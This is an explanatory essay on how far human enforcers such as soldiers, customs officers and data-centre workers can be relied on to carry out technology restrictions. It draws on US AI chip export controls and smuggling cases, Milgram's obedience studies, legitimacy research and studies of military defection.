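# Can Human Enforcers Be Relied On to Carry Out Restrictions on Powerful Technologies?

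## What it means to rely on human enforcers

A restriction on a technology is a rule that forbids, limits or stops its production, sale, transfer or use. Examples include bans on chemical weapons, orders to shut down a reactor, and the controls that the United States has placed since October 2022 on advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Restrictions depend on enforcers, the people who carry them out, such as soldiers, police, licensing officers, inspectors, customs officers, dockers and engineers. Psychologists, political scientists and students of public administration have long studied when such people follow their orders and when they don't.

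Many people help carry out the American chip controls, with ministers and their advisers at the top. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the newest chip rule in November 2026 at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule adds five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, to the destinations for which exporters need a licence, a list that already included China.

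An application then goes to a licensing officer. Under BIS regulations, the officer analyses the documents, assesses how reliable each party to the deal is and considers any available intelligence. Other departments may also review the file. If the officer approves a sale to a front company, the shipment becomes lawful on paper and nobody further along has an obvious reason to stop it. Investigators come next. *Authorities of the Bureau of Industry and Security, Office of Export Enforcement*, the section of the BIS regulations on their powers, both permits and requires them to act. They pursue violations, build cases with prosecutors and, according to BIS, help train customs officers to spot suspicious cargo. If an investigator drops a lead, the customs officer at the airport may never hear of it, and has perhaps a few minutes to decide whether to hold a crate.

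Warehouse workers may handle the goods before any customs officer does. Prosecutors allege, in charges described in the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (December 2025), that people working for a New York businessman, Fanyue Gong, replaced the Nvidia labels on graphics processing units (GPUs) with the name of a nonexistent company, "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Anyone in the warehouse who understood what was happening could have stopped the shipment with a phone call, while a customs officer reading the papers afterwards would have found the scheme much harder to detect.

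### Who the enforcers are

Enforcers can usefully be grouped by what they are ordered to do, regardless of who employs them. Security forces (soldiers and police) use or threaten force to clear crowds, seize buildings, arrest smugglers and guard sites. Officials inspect and decide, which includes opening crates, auditing books, granting or denying licences, and choosing which leads to follow. Workers handle the technology itself and can switch it off. They include dockers, warehouse hands, engineers who can power down a data centre, and company employees who check where a customer's goods are really going.

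The new chip rule depends heavily on that company employee. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. According to Katten, the law presumes that the supplier knows this if the data centre won't give information about its customers. Someone in a sales or compliance department therefore has to ask the awkward question of who those customers are before any official sees the case.

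Workers also differ from soldiers in their principal, the person or body that gives an enforcer orders. A soldier's principal is the state, while a warehouse worker's is an employer, who may stand to make money by breaking the state's rule. If the charges against Gong are right, the people who changed the labels helped to defeat the restriction by obeying their boss.

### Compliance, and the ways it fails

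Compliance means carrying out an order with the effort it requires. On 15 October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 servers containing advanced AI chips, worth over $12 million, in a shipment declared as ordinary electronic goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The officers were enforcing Malaysia's own permit rule for such chips.

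Shirking means appearing to comply while doing less than the order requires. For example, an officer might glance at a declaration, see that every box is filled in and wave the shipment on. A supervisor who counts checks will see no difference between this and a proper check. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who studies civil resistance, lists the usual forms of shirking as foot-dragging, calling in sick and deliberately doing a bad job. Chenoweth quotes the Serbian organiser Ivan Marovic on their appeal: "Insubordination is easy to punish, but incompetence is not."

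An enforcer who refuses, unlike one who shirks, lets the principal know that he is declining the order. Chenoweth's account of a 1986 confrontation in the Philippines includes both. President Ferdinand Marcos had sent tanks against a camp of rebel officers. When civilians stood in the way, commanders ordered the troops to clear them with live fire. The officer in charge shirked by stalling, telling his superiors that his men were still getting into position. Pilots sent to attack the area openly refused to fire, and one of them cited the civilians who would die.

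Defection goes further than refusal, since the enforcer leaves the principal's side and helps the people the order targeted. Chenoweth uses the word more broadly, for everything from foot-dragging to a coup, but the narrow sense distinguishes defection from refusal, which has very different consequences. In Tunisia, senior commanders reportedly refused President Ben Ali's orders to attack unarmed protesters, but neither joined the protesters nor turned on him. In Libya and Syria, parts of the army joined the opposition with their weapons and fought the regime. *Interacting with Security Forces* (2025), Nennstiel's review of research on disobedient security forces, places such behaviour on scales from covert to overt, individual to collective, and passive to active. Real cases move along these scales, and a refusal can quickly become a defection.

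Sabotage means using one's post to work against the order. A saboteur may be as secretive as a shirker, but wants the order to fail, while a shirker may only want an easier day. The clearest recent allegations concern Super Micro, an American server maker. The Justice Department announced the case in March 2026 in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office, of steering servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. The two allegedly helped prepare false records so that the company would approve the orders, and had thousands of dummy servers set out in warehouses to fool its compliance team. An auditor in the same case looks more like a shirker, at least from the account in The Next Web's *The dummy server and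 the chip war*. Prosecutors say he was off site entertaining himself when he should have been at an inspection. If he stayed away so that the fakes would pass, however, he was a saboteur too.

These claims are still before the courts. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by December 2026 a third defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, had pleaded guilty, Liaw had pleaded not guilty, and Chang was still at large.

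In all these cases the enforcer falls short of the order. In obstruction from above, by contrast, a principal prevents willing enforcers from enforcing a rule that is in force. This is easy to confuse with a change to the rule itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for some chips bound for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The change widened licensing officers' discretion, their room to decide whether and how to apply a rule, so an officer who approves a sale under the new policy is complying with it. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, was different. BIS issued it in January 2025, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting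 GPU Remote Access* (2026). An investigator who wanted to apply the rule during the roughly eighteen months between that announcement and the rescission would have met obstruction from above, although there may have been no such investigator.

### The principal-agent problem

A principal who hands a task to an agent, here the enforcer, cannot ensure it is done well just by insisting, because the principal cannot see everything the agent does and the two do not want exactly the same things. Economists and political scientists call this the principal-agent problem. For example, a customs chief can count how many crates an officer opened but cannot see how hard the officer looked, and the officer would like to get home on time.

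Some simple algebra shows how the two halves of the problem interact. Let *c* be what it costs an enforcer to do the job properly, in effort, in danger or in bribes turned down. Let *q* be the chance that the principal notices if the job is done badly, and *F* the penalty that follows. An enforcer who cares about nothing else will comply when

*qF* > *c*.

If either *q* or *F* is zero, the left side is zero, however large the other is. LibreTexts' *Principal Agent Problems*, a chapter of an open textbook, makes the same point in words: monitoring and penalties each achieve little without the other. When discovery is unlikely, the loss needed to deter someone can be very large. An inspector who can earn $10,000 by leaving a crate shut, with a one per cent chance of discovery, would need to fear losing more than $1 million.

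Most inspectors do not take the money, so the formula must be missing something. One fix is to add a term *v* for how much the enforcer personally values the order's success, which makes the condition *v* + *qF* > *c*. An officer who thinks the chip controls protect the country may work carefully even when no supervisor is watching. If the officer thinks the controls are foolish, *v* is zero or negative, and a strongly negative *v* can lead to sabotage. Brehm and Gates (1997), in *Working, Shirking and Sabotage*, studied this choice among American public employees using formal models, computer simulations, surveys, observation and administrative records. A reviewer remarked that the officials in the book seem committed and hard-working. The formula's first version left out this kind of commitment.

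Treating an agency as though it had one will can also mislead. In a later article, *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad* (2015), Brehm and Gates contrast research that treats an agency as a single agent with research that follows the individuals inside it, and they prefer the second approach. The difference matters in practice for restrictions. Suppose a customs post catches 90 per cent of the contraband that passes through it. Every officer may miss one crate in ten, or nine officers out of ten may miss nothing while the other takes bribes, in which case a smuggler needs only to learn that officer's shifts.

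### Reliability, will and means

It is safer to define reliability as the probability that given people will carry out a given order under given conditions than as a fixed trait of those people. If the people, the order or the conditions change, the probability may change too, so a good record on one kind of order is only weak evidence about another. In the Philippine case, the troops whom Marcos sent were loyal enough to drive tanks up to the rebel camp, but they would not fire on the civilians in front of it, some of whom were nuns kneeling in prayer.

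An enforcer can fail for lack of will or lack of means. Reliability is therefore *w* × *m*, where *w* is the chance that the enforcer tries in earnest and *m* is the chance that an earnest attempt succeeds. In a hypothetical case where 95 per cent of inspectors try but only 30 per cent of earnest attempts find the contraband, reliability is about 29 per cent. If every inspector tried, it would rise to 30 per cent, while better tools that doubled *m* would raise it to 57 per cent.

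In several of the chip cases, enforcers seem to have lacked the means to enforce the restrictions. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors say that his papers named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where shipments needed no licence at the time, and that freight companies then sent the servers on. An officer in California who opened one of those crates would have found restricted servers bound for a permitted country. Without knowing the real destination, the officer would have had no legal ground to hold them. The November 2026 rule provides some of that ground by requiring a licence for shipments to either country unless the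 recipient has its headquarters in the United States.

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say that Sun and another broker prepared for a Commerce Department inspection by using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers. An inspector deceived by such dummies has not shirked. Some of the dummies had already been used in the company's own audit in August 2025, which limits how far several checks can make up for the weakness of each. If two checks each miss half of all diverted shipments, and miss them independently, only a quarter get past both. But when the same props can fool both, the second check adds very little.

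Enforcers also need staff, money and access to files. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the departments reviewing licence applications lacked easy access to all the relevant information about the parties (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Better information sharing would strengthen export controls, report says*). A former head of the Los Angeles field office of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected a larger budget to allow more investigations and faster ones (Export Compliance Daily, *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement*, 2025).

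It is hard for outsiders to tell a lack of will from a lack of means, because a lack of means is the best excuse for shirking. The Philippine officer who said that his men were not yet in position was claiming a lack of means. One rough test is to supply what was missing and see whether results improve. If an office gets the staff and data it asked for and still finds nothing, a lack of will becomes the more likely explanation, though smugglers may also have become better at avoiding detection.

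Reliability in this sense can be good or bad. During the campaign that brought down Slobodan Milošević, Serbian police ignored a radio order to shoot at protesters marching on Belgrade. Chenoweth reports that one of them later said the choice was easy because he knew his children were in the crowd. Few people would wish he had obeyed. But he substituted his own judgement for his orders, as does an inspector who thinks a sound rule is silly and signs for a crate he never opened. Supervision and penalties strict enough to make the inspector follow the rule would also have pressed the policeman to shoot. A machine that left neither of them any discretion would have opened the crate, but it would also have fired on the crowd.

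## Why individuals obey orders and when they stop

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, found that most people obeyed orders that were painful to carry out, even though they faced almost no penalty for refusing. The formula *qF* > *c* predicts that people will refuse in such a situation.

### Milgram's experiment

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from around New Haven, including postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers, for what he said was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an accomplice, posing as another volunteer, the "learner". The teacher watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room, and then sat at a machine with 30 switches running from 15 to 450 volts. The labels above them began at "Slight Shock" and reached "Danger: Severe Shock" near the top of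 the range. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to give a shock one switch higher than the last. The shocks were fake, but every teacher first felt a real one of 45 volts.

At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter gave up to four prompts in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended. The teacher could keep his $4.50 fee whatever he did.

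In Milgram's experiment, 26 of the 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Yale psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted that about 1 per cent would. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and nine of the 14 who refused did so right after one of the two shocks that made the learner pound on the wall. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered as they gave the shocks, and Milgram had to halt one session when a man's nervous laughter turned into a violent seizure.

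In the formula's terms, *F* was zero and *c* was high, yet 65 per cent complied. With 40 people, the margin of error on that figure is about 15 points either way. Embarrassment may be part of the explanation. To stop, a teacher had to tell a scientist to his face that the experiment was wrong, and Milgram thought, in *The Perils of Obedience*, that many were afraid of seeming arrogant or rude.

### What raised and lowered obedience

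Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. In *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry checked the results against his handwritten data sheets. The table gives their counts for the versions that are most relevant to enforcers.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learner pounds on the wall (first experiment) | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Teacher hears the learner's cries from the next room | 25 of 40 | 63% |
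| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 | 23% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 93% |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 3% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Experimenter hands his authority to another volunteer | 11 of 20 | 55% |
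| Study moves to a shabby office in Bridgeport | 19 of 40 | 48% |

Few of the teachers wanted to hurt anyone, since those who could choose their own shock level gave less than 60 volts on average. Haslam and colleagues compared 21 of the experiment's versions statistically and found that explicit direction from the experimenter had the largest effect on obedience.

The telephone result includes some shirking as well as open refusal. In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram reports that some teachers told the experimenter they were raising the voltage but kept pressing the lowest switch. Even with the experimenter in the room, some teachers tried to obey "only slightly" by touching the switches as briefly as they could. The experimenter could often get a disobedient teacher to resume by returning to the laboratory.

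The version in which someone else pressed the switch is the closest to office work. The teacher only read out the word pairs, and most teachers said afterwards that the person at the switch was responsible. Many people who carry out the chip controls are in a similar position, since a licensing officer or a freight clerk handles one document in a long chain. This should make them more willing to do their part of an order they dislike, but it may also make them more willing to pass along a shipment they suspect is illegal.

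Milgram also found that when two experimenters of equal rank disagreed about whether to go on, no teacher gave a shock past that point. When two peers refused to go on, obedience fell to one in ten. The effect of peers matters a great deal in a large force, where one refusal can lead to others.

### Replications and criticism

No ethics board would now approve the full experiment, so later researchers have stopped it early. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger stopped at 150 volts, when the learner in most of Milgram's versions first demands to be let out. Most of Milgram's participants who passed that point went on to the end. Burger found that 70 per cent of his participants were ready to continue, against about 82 per cent in the comparable Milgram version. *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (2017), by Dariusz Doliński and colleagues, reports a similar study in Poland,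 in which about 90 per cent of 80 people pressed the tenth and last switch. Neither figure can be compared directly with Milgram's 65 per cent, because nobody knows how many of these people would have gone on to 450 volts.

*Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes a more recent replication, which found people as ready to follow harmful orders from a woman as from a man. Milgram's finding that only 4 in 40 people obeyed after watching others refuse now looks less secure. Burger had some participants watch another person refuse, and they obeyed as often as those who saw no refusal, according to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a chapter of an online textbook. The difference may be due to Milgram using two refusers and Burger only one.

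Critics have also found problems in Milgram's archive. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went well beyond the four scripted prompts, so some of the "obedient" teachers gave in to more pressure than the published method describes. Others may have suspected a trick. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*, analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant and found that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed in the shocks gave lower ones on average than those who had doubts. The 65 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly give a dangerous shock. The finding is hard to interpret, though, because people who gave strong shocks had a reason to say later that they never believed the shocks were real.

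*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes the newest reanalysis, in which David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 recordings. For every shock, the teacher was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient teachers kept to this procedure throughout. Often they read the next question over the learner's screams, so that he could not have heard it. On average they broke the procedure in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6 per cent for those who later quit. Part of this gap may be due to timing, because violations rose as the protests grew and the teachers who quit left before the end.

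Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the orderly scientific study had collapsed and that the experimenter's silence about the broken rules worked as a kind of coercion. The critic Hollis Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, calls the findings a substantial reassessment of Milgram but not a total overthrow. The findings also matter for how a principal measures compliance, because many of Milgram's obedient teachers did the one thing the experimenter was counting and neglected the rest.

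### Submission or shared purpose

Milgram explained his results as submission to authority. He argued that a person under orders comes to see himself as the instrument of someone else's wishes. His conscience then concerns how well he does the job, and he leaves responsibility for the outcome to whoever gave the order. One teacher, whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi, insisted that he would not kill the man next door and asked who would take responsibility. The experimenter said he would take it, and Prozi went on to 450 volts.

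The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has since found some evidence that orders change a person's state of mind. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, a review of her work, reports that brain scans of people giving shocks differ depending on whether they are following orders or choosing freely. But this does not establish that people following orders have handed over responsibility.

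According to a rival account, engaged followership, people obey because they identify with the authority and its purpose. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that people do terrible things when a leader they identify with presents them as virtuous. On this view, Milgram's participants thought they were helping science. The history of the Holocaust, which Milgram used to support his own account, may fit this one better. *Shock Treatment*, a later restaging of Milgram's work, cites research finding that Nazi officials knew what they were doing, believed in it and showed initiative.

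The experimenter's prompts provide a more direct test. "The experiment requires that you continue" appeals to the purpose, while the fourth prompt, "You have no other choice", is simply an order. Burger and two colleagues reviewed his recordings in 2011 and found that nobody continued after hearing the fourth prompt. This alone proves little, because anyone who heard it had already resisted the first three. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney therefore ran an online analogue in 2014 that gave each participant only one kind of prompt, and appeals to science again worked better than orders.

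Other evidence for engaged followership is weaker. The Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts* reports that Reicher, Haslam and Joanne Smith asked 32 academic psychologists and 96 first-year students to judge how far each version of Milgram's experiment would lead teachers to identify with the experimenter or the learner. The judgements tracked the obedience rates, but the judges had never been teachers in the experiment themselves. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) told participants that an unpleasant online task would advance either neuroscience or social science. In the first two studies, participants went further with the task when it was for neuroscience, which they presumably saw as more scientific, but the third study did not replicate the result.

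Milgram's results probably have more than one cause. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a 2025 paper on Milgram's theory, lists several others, including the social norm against openly defying authority, the surprise of being given an unexpected role and the tendency to continue what one has begun. Engaged followership explains well why a reason works better than a bare command. It explains Prozi's obedience less well, because he seems to have believed in very little of what he was doing by the end. A principal who wants a restriction enforced should put a superior in the room with the enforcers if Milgram is right, and make sure they know what the restriction is for if Haslam and Reicher are right.

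### Legitimacy and the rule one disagrees with

Many enforcers will never share the purpose of a restriction, but some of them will carry it out anyway because they think the authority behind it has the right to decide. The psychologist Tom Tyler did the best-known work on this belief, called legitimacy. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and about half of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler allowed for other differences between them. The perceived risk of punishment mattered much less. Legitimacy depended heavily on whether people thought the authorities had treated them fairly and listened to them, and less on whether they had got the result they wanted.

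The Chicago study relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, and its subjects were citizens rather than enforcers. In 2007 Tyler, Patrick Callahan and Jeffrey Frost published a survey of law enforcement officers and soldiers, with similar results. Those who thought their organisation's rules were legitimate and matched their own values reported following them more, and fair treatment by the organisation encouraged both beliefs.

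Legitimacy can be added to the formula as a felt duty to obey, *d*, so that an enforcer complies when

*v* + *d* + *qF* > *c*.

Suppose a careful inspection takes a customs officer 3 units of effort and the expected penalty for skipping it is 1. If the officer thinks the restriction pointless, *v* is 0, and she will do the inspection as long as *d* is more than 2. If she thinks it unfair, so that *v* is −2, *d* must be more than 4. Tyler's work thus predicts that an officer who disagrees with a rule will often enforce it properly if she trusts the agency that made it. It also predicts that if the agency treats her or the people she inspects unfairly, she will start to shirk, beginning where nobody is watching.

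Milgram's experiments offer less support for the role of legitimacy than textbooks often suggest. Obedience was somewhat lower in the Bridgeport office than at Yale, but Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting. More than half the participants obeyed another volunteer whom the experimenter had put in charge. However, an hour in a laboratory may be too short to test legitimacy, because participants had not experienced years of fair or unfair treatment by the person giving the orders.

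### The duty to refuse

Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse some orders. The modern rule grew out of the trials after the Second World War. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal stated that a superior's order did not free a defendant from responsibility, though it might reduce the sentence. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a subordinate can plead superior orders to a war crime only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The article treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

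American military law reaches a similar result. The Manual for Courts-Martial presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so a subordinate disobeys it at his own risk. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless he knew that it was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

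An Israeli military court gave the best-known description of the test in 1958, after border police shot dead nearly fifty villagers at Kafr Qasim who were coming home from work, unaware that a curfew had begun. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has something like a black flag flying over it, so that anyone can see it is forbidden. The police were enforcing a restriction, and an ordinary curfew order would not have met this test. Their order was manifestly unlawful because it told them to shoot anyone who broke the curfew.

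The duty to refuse unlawful orders rarely covers an order that is merely doubtful, because the legal risk lies in refusing. Suppose a soldier thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an order to seize a warehouse of chips exceeds the government's powers. He may go to prison if he refuses and a court upholds the order, but he has a good defence if he obeys and a court strikes it down, since lawyers themselves disagreed. A soldier who wants to stay out of trouble will therefore obey even though he thinks the order is probably unlawful. Most disputes about technology restrictions involve this kind of doubt, because they depend on what a statute allows, and judges may take months to decide them.

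Civilian federal employees in the United States have statutory protection if they refuse an order that would require them to break the law, but they take a risk if the order turns out to be lawful. Private workers usually have to rely on employment law, which varies from place to place.

### What troops say they would do

Most serving American troops seem to understand that they have a duty to uphold the constitution and humanitarian law even against orders. In a 2025 survey of 818 active-duty service members by the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 80 per cent understood this duty (UMass Amherst, 2025). Just over 40 per cent gave specific examples of orders they would feel compelled to disobey. *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (Asia Times, 2025), written by the survey's organisers, reports that the most common example was harming civilians, which 26 per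 cent mentioned without prompting. Others mentioned torturing prisoners or harming fellow troops.

These are the easy cases, in which the order is plainly illegal. Some respondents doubted that US law would help them with harder ones. Kiowa County Press' *Just follow orders or obey the law?* reports that more respondents named international law than US law as the standard for recognising an illegal order, and that some implied US law might come to permit acts that international law forbids. The organisers say in Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty* that the military conditions troops to obey and does not train them in legal nuance.

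Soldiers who know their duty may also fail to act on it. *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, from UMass Amherst, quotes a column by the lab's director, Charli Carpenter, who calls it "a murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey "when push comes to shove". Milgram's results support her caution. The psychiatrists he consulted underestimated obedience, expecting about one person in a thousand to give the highest shock. They were predicting how strangers would behave, and people have even more reason to judge themselves favourably. Survey respondents also have time to think and no officer standing over them. Soldiers who have received such orders provide better evidence, such as those sent to South Korea's parliament under martial law in December 2024.

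### A telephone order to cut the power

Suppose a government official telephones a technician on the night shift at a data centre and orders him to cut the power to a computing hall. Only 9 of Milgram's 40 teachers obeyed fully when the orders came by telephone, but that figure is a poor guide here because those teachers could hear a man screaming, and the experimenter's absence made it easier to spare him. The technician sees only racks of machines, so his conscience will probably not trouble him much unless the hall also serves something like a hospital. Even then, he could not see or hear the possible victims, and Milgram's results suggest that this would make him more willing to obey.

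The technician is more likely to hesitate because he does not know who is calling. A careful technician would ring back to check, and the official might mistake the delay for refusal. His manager may also be telling him to keep the hall running. The law on manifestly unlawful orders is little help, since he is not a soldier and switching off computers is not plainly criminal. He needs to know whether the official has the power to give the order. If he believes the official does, and has heard a reason that makes sense to him, both Tyler's work and engaged followership suggest that he will probably obey.

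A technician ordered by phone to shut down a data centre could also say that the power is off and leave half the racks running. The participants who lied to Milgram's experimenter believed that nobody could see which switch they were pressing. A data centre's electricity use is much easier to check, and an official who can read the meter during the call will know within minutes whether the technician has cut the power.

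## When soldiers and police refuse

Most of what researchers know about enforcers refusing real orders comes from cases where a government sent soldiers or police against a crowd demanding its removal. These refusals have decided who ruled a country, so they are better documented than a customs officer's refusal would be. They also differ from the refusals in Milgram's laboratory, because a soldier acts alongside others, has a career to lose, and may go to prison for either obeying or disobeying.

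### How often armies refuse

*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) covers 40 cases from 1946 to 2014 in which mostly peaceful protesters demanded an autocrat's removal, the police failed to contain them, and the ruler needed the army. In 19 cases, slightly less than half, the army defended the ruler with large-scale violence against the protesters. In 15 it shifted its loyalty, either staying in barracks or openly backing the protesters, and in the other six it staged a coup.

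Of the 15 rulers whose armies shifted loyalty, 13 lost office within a year, and so did all six who faced coups. Of the 19 whose troops obeyed and attacked the protesters, 12 also lost office.

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared major resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that non-violent ones succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Defections by security forces seem to explain part of the difference. According to Nennstiel, the two researchers later analysed 80 non-violent campaigns and found that major defections raised the likelihood of success by nearly 60 per cent. That figure probably overstates the effect of defections, because soldiers are quicker to abandon a government that is already losing. Some campaigns, such as Nepal's in 2006, achieved at least some of their goals without many defections.

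### Reasons for refusing

Soldiers find it harder to fire on people like themselves. The political scientist Sharan Grewal asked 72 retired senior officers in Tunisia what they would do if ordered to fire on protesters, and summarised the results in Good Authority in 2019. Officers from the country's neglected interior, where many protests begin, were almost twice as likely as officers from the coast to say they would side with the protesters. Grewal thinks similar ties explain why Algeria's army abandoned President Abdelaziz Bouteflika in 2019. The army had crushed Islamists in the 1990s and Berbers in the 2000s, but the 2019 crowds included both groups and many others.

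Ethnic difference has the opposite effect. Soldiers from a different ethnic group from the protesters tend to see a protest as a threat to themselves as well as to the government. According to the research Nennstiel reviews, this is partly because they expect everyone to assume they are loyal to the ruler, so they have little hope that the opposition would welcome them.

Armies also have institutional interests, such as their budget, unity and influence over policy. In Grewal's survey, officers dissatisfied with the army's political influence were significantly more supportive of defection. *Staying Quartered* (Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham, 2014) compared seven armies that stayed in barracks during uprisings (in Serbia, Argentina, Georgia, Ukraine, Ecuador, Tunisia and Egypt) with three that obeyed (in Bolivia, Iran and Bahrain). Five of the seven had clear complaints about money, equipment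 or living conditions, and the other two had partial ones. All seven thought putting down protests was the wrong job for soldiers. The researchers found neither these complaints nor this view in the three obedient armies.

Whether the orders were legal mattered less than one might expect. Four of the seven armies refused orders that had no legal basis, but the armies of Georgia, Egypt and Ecuador refused orders that their countries' laws allowed.

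In this comparison, grievances, ideas about the army's role and sympathy for the public occurred together in nearly all ten countries, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Some of the evidence is also nearly circular. Pion-Berlin and colleagues cite the Egyptian high command's promise not to fire as a sign of its allegiance to the people, but the generals made that promise during the crisis, when they may already have decided, for other reasons, not to fire.

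Conscription predicts refusal less well than is often assumed. Conscripts should refuse more often because they resemble the population they come from, have less of a career to protect and spend less time under military indoctrination. Nennstiel reports statistical and comparative studies that support this, and cites Pion-Berlin and colleagues among them. But Pion-Berlin and colleagues found in their own comparison that conscription did not distinguish armies that refused from those that obeyed. Conscripts obeyed in Iran and Bolivia, while a volunteer army refused in Argentina.

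Soldiers also consider who will be in power next year. The formula for compliance can include this. An open refusal is always noticed, so *q* is 1. Let *s* be the chance that the ruler survives, *F* the ruler's penalty for refusing and *P* the penalty that a new government would impose for having obeyed. A soldier then obeys when

*v* + *d* + *sF* > *c* + (1 − *s*)*P*.

Suppose that, for a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd, conscience and danger outweigh his convictions and sense of duty by 3 units, *F* is 10 and *P* is 6. He will obey if he puts the ruler's chances above 56 per cent. If he has no fear of prosecution for obeying, *P* is 0 and he will obey if he puts them above 30 per cent.

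Large crowds lower a soldier's estimate of *s*. According to figures Nennstiel quotes from Chenoweth and Stephan, the largest non-violent campaigns had about a 60 per cent chance of producing defections, and the smallest a far lower one. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* points out that such judgements can be self-fulfilling, because a soldier who leaves a government he thinks is doomed makes its fall more likely.

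Fear of prosecution can also keep an army loyal. An officer who has tortured prisoners may face trial if the ruler falls, even if he now refuses orders, so he has a strong reason to keep the ruler in power. Some protest movements have therefore promised not to prosecute past abuses. Nennstiel notes that filming soldiers is a riskier tactic because it may restrain those who have not yet hurt anyone but convince those who have that they can never change sides.

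Non-violent protest makes refusal easier because soldiers are in less danger and have less excuse to shoot. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that non-violent campaigns made shirking, public criticism of the government and withdrawal of support more likely. Desertion and side-switching were more likely in violent campaigns, perhaps because an armed movement gives a deserter somewhere to go. A government facing peaceful crowds should therefore worry at least as much about troops who shirk as about troops who mutiny.

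Croissant and colleagues' counts allow a rough comparison of several of these explanations. The table shows the share of armies that used large-scale violence, with the last column calculated by subtraction from their totals.

| Feature of the case | Army attacked protesters where present | Where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Military-led regime | 9 of 12 (75%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Officers chosen for ethnic, regional or similar ties to the ruler | 11 of 17 (65%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
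| Army with a record of serious abuses | 14 of 25 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Socially diverse protest movement | 15 of 34 (44%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Security agency that watches or balances the army | 12 of 28 (43%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |

With only 40 cases, chance could account for most of these gaps. The researchers conclude that no single factor predicts an army's response, and that a protest movement's diversity is a weak predictor.

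### Rival forces and specialised forces

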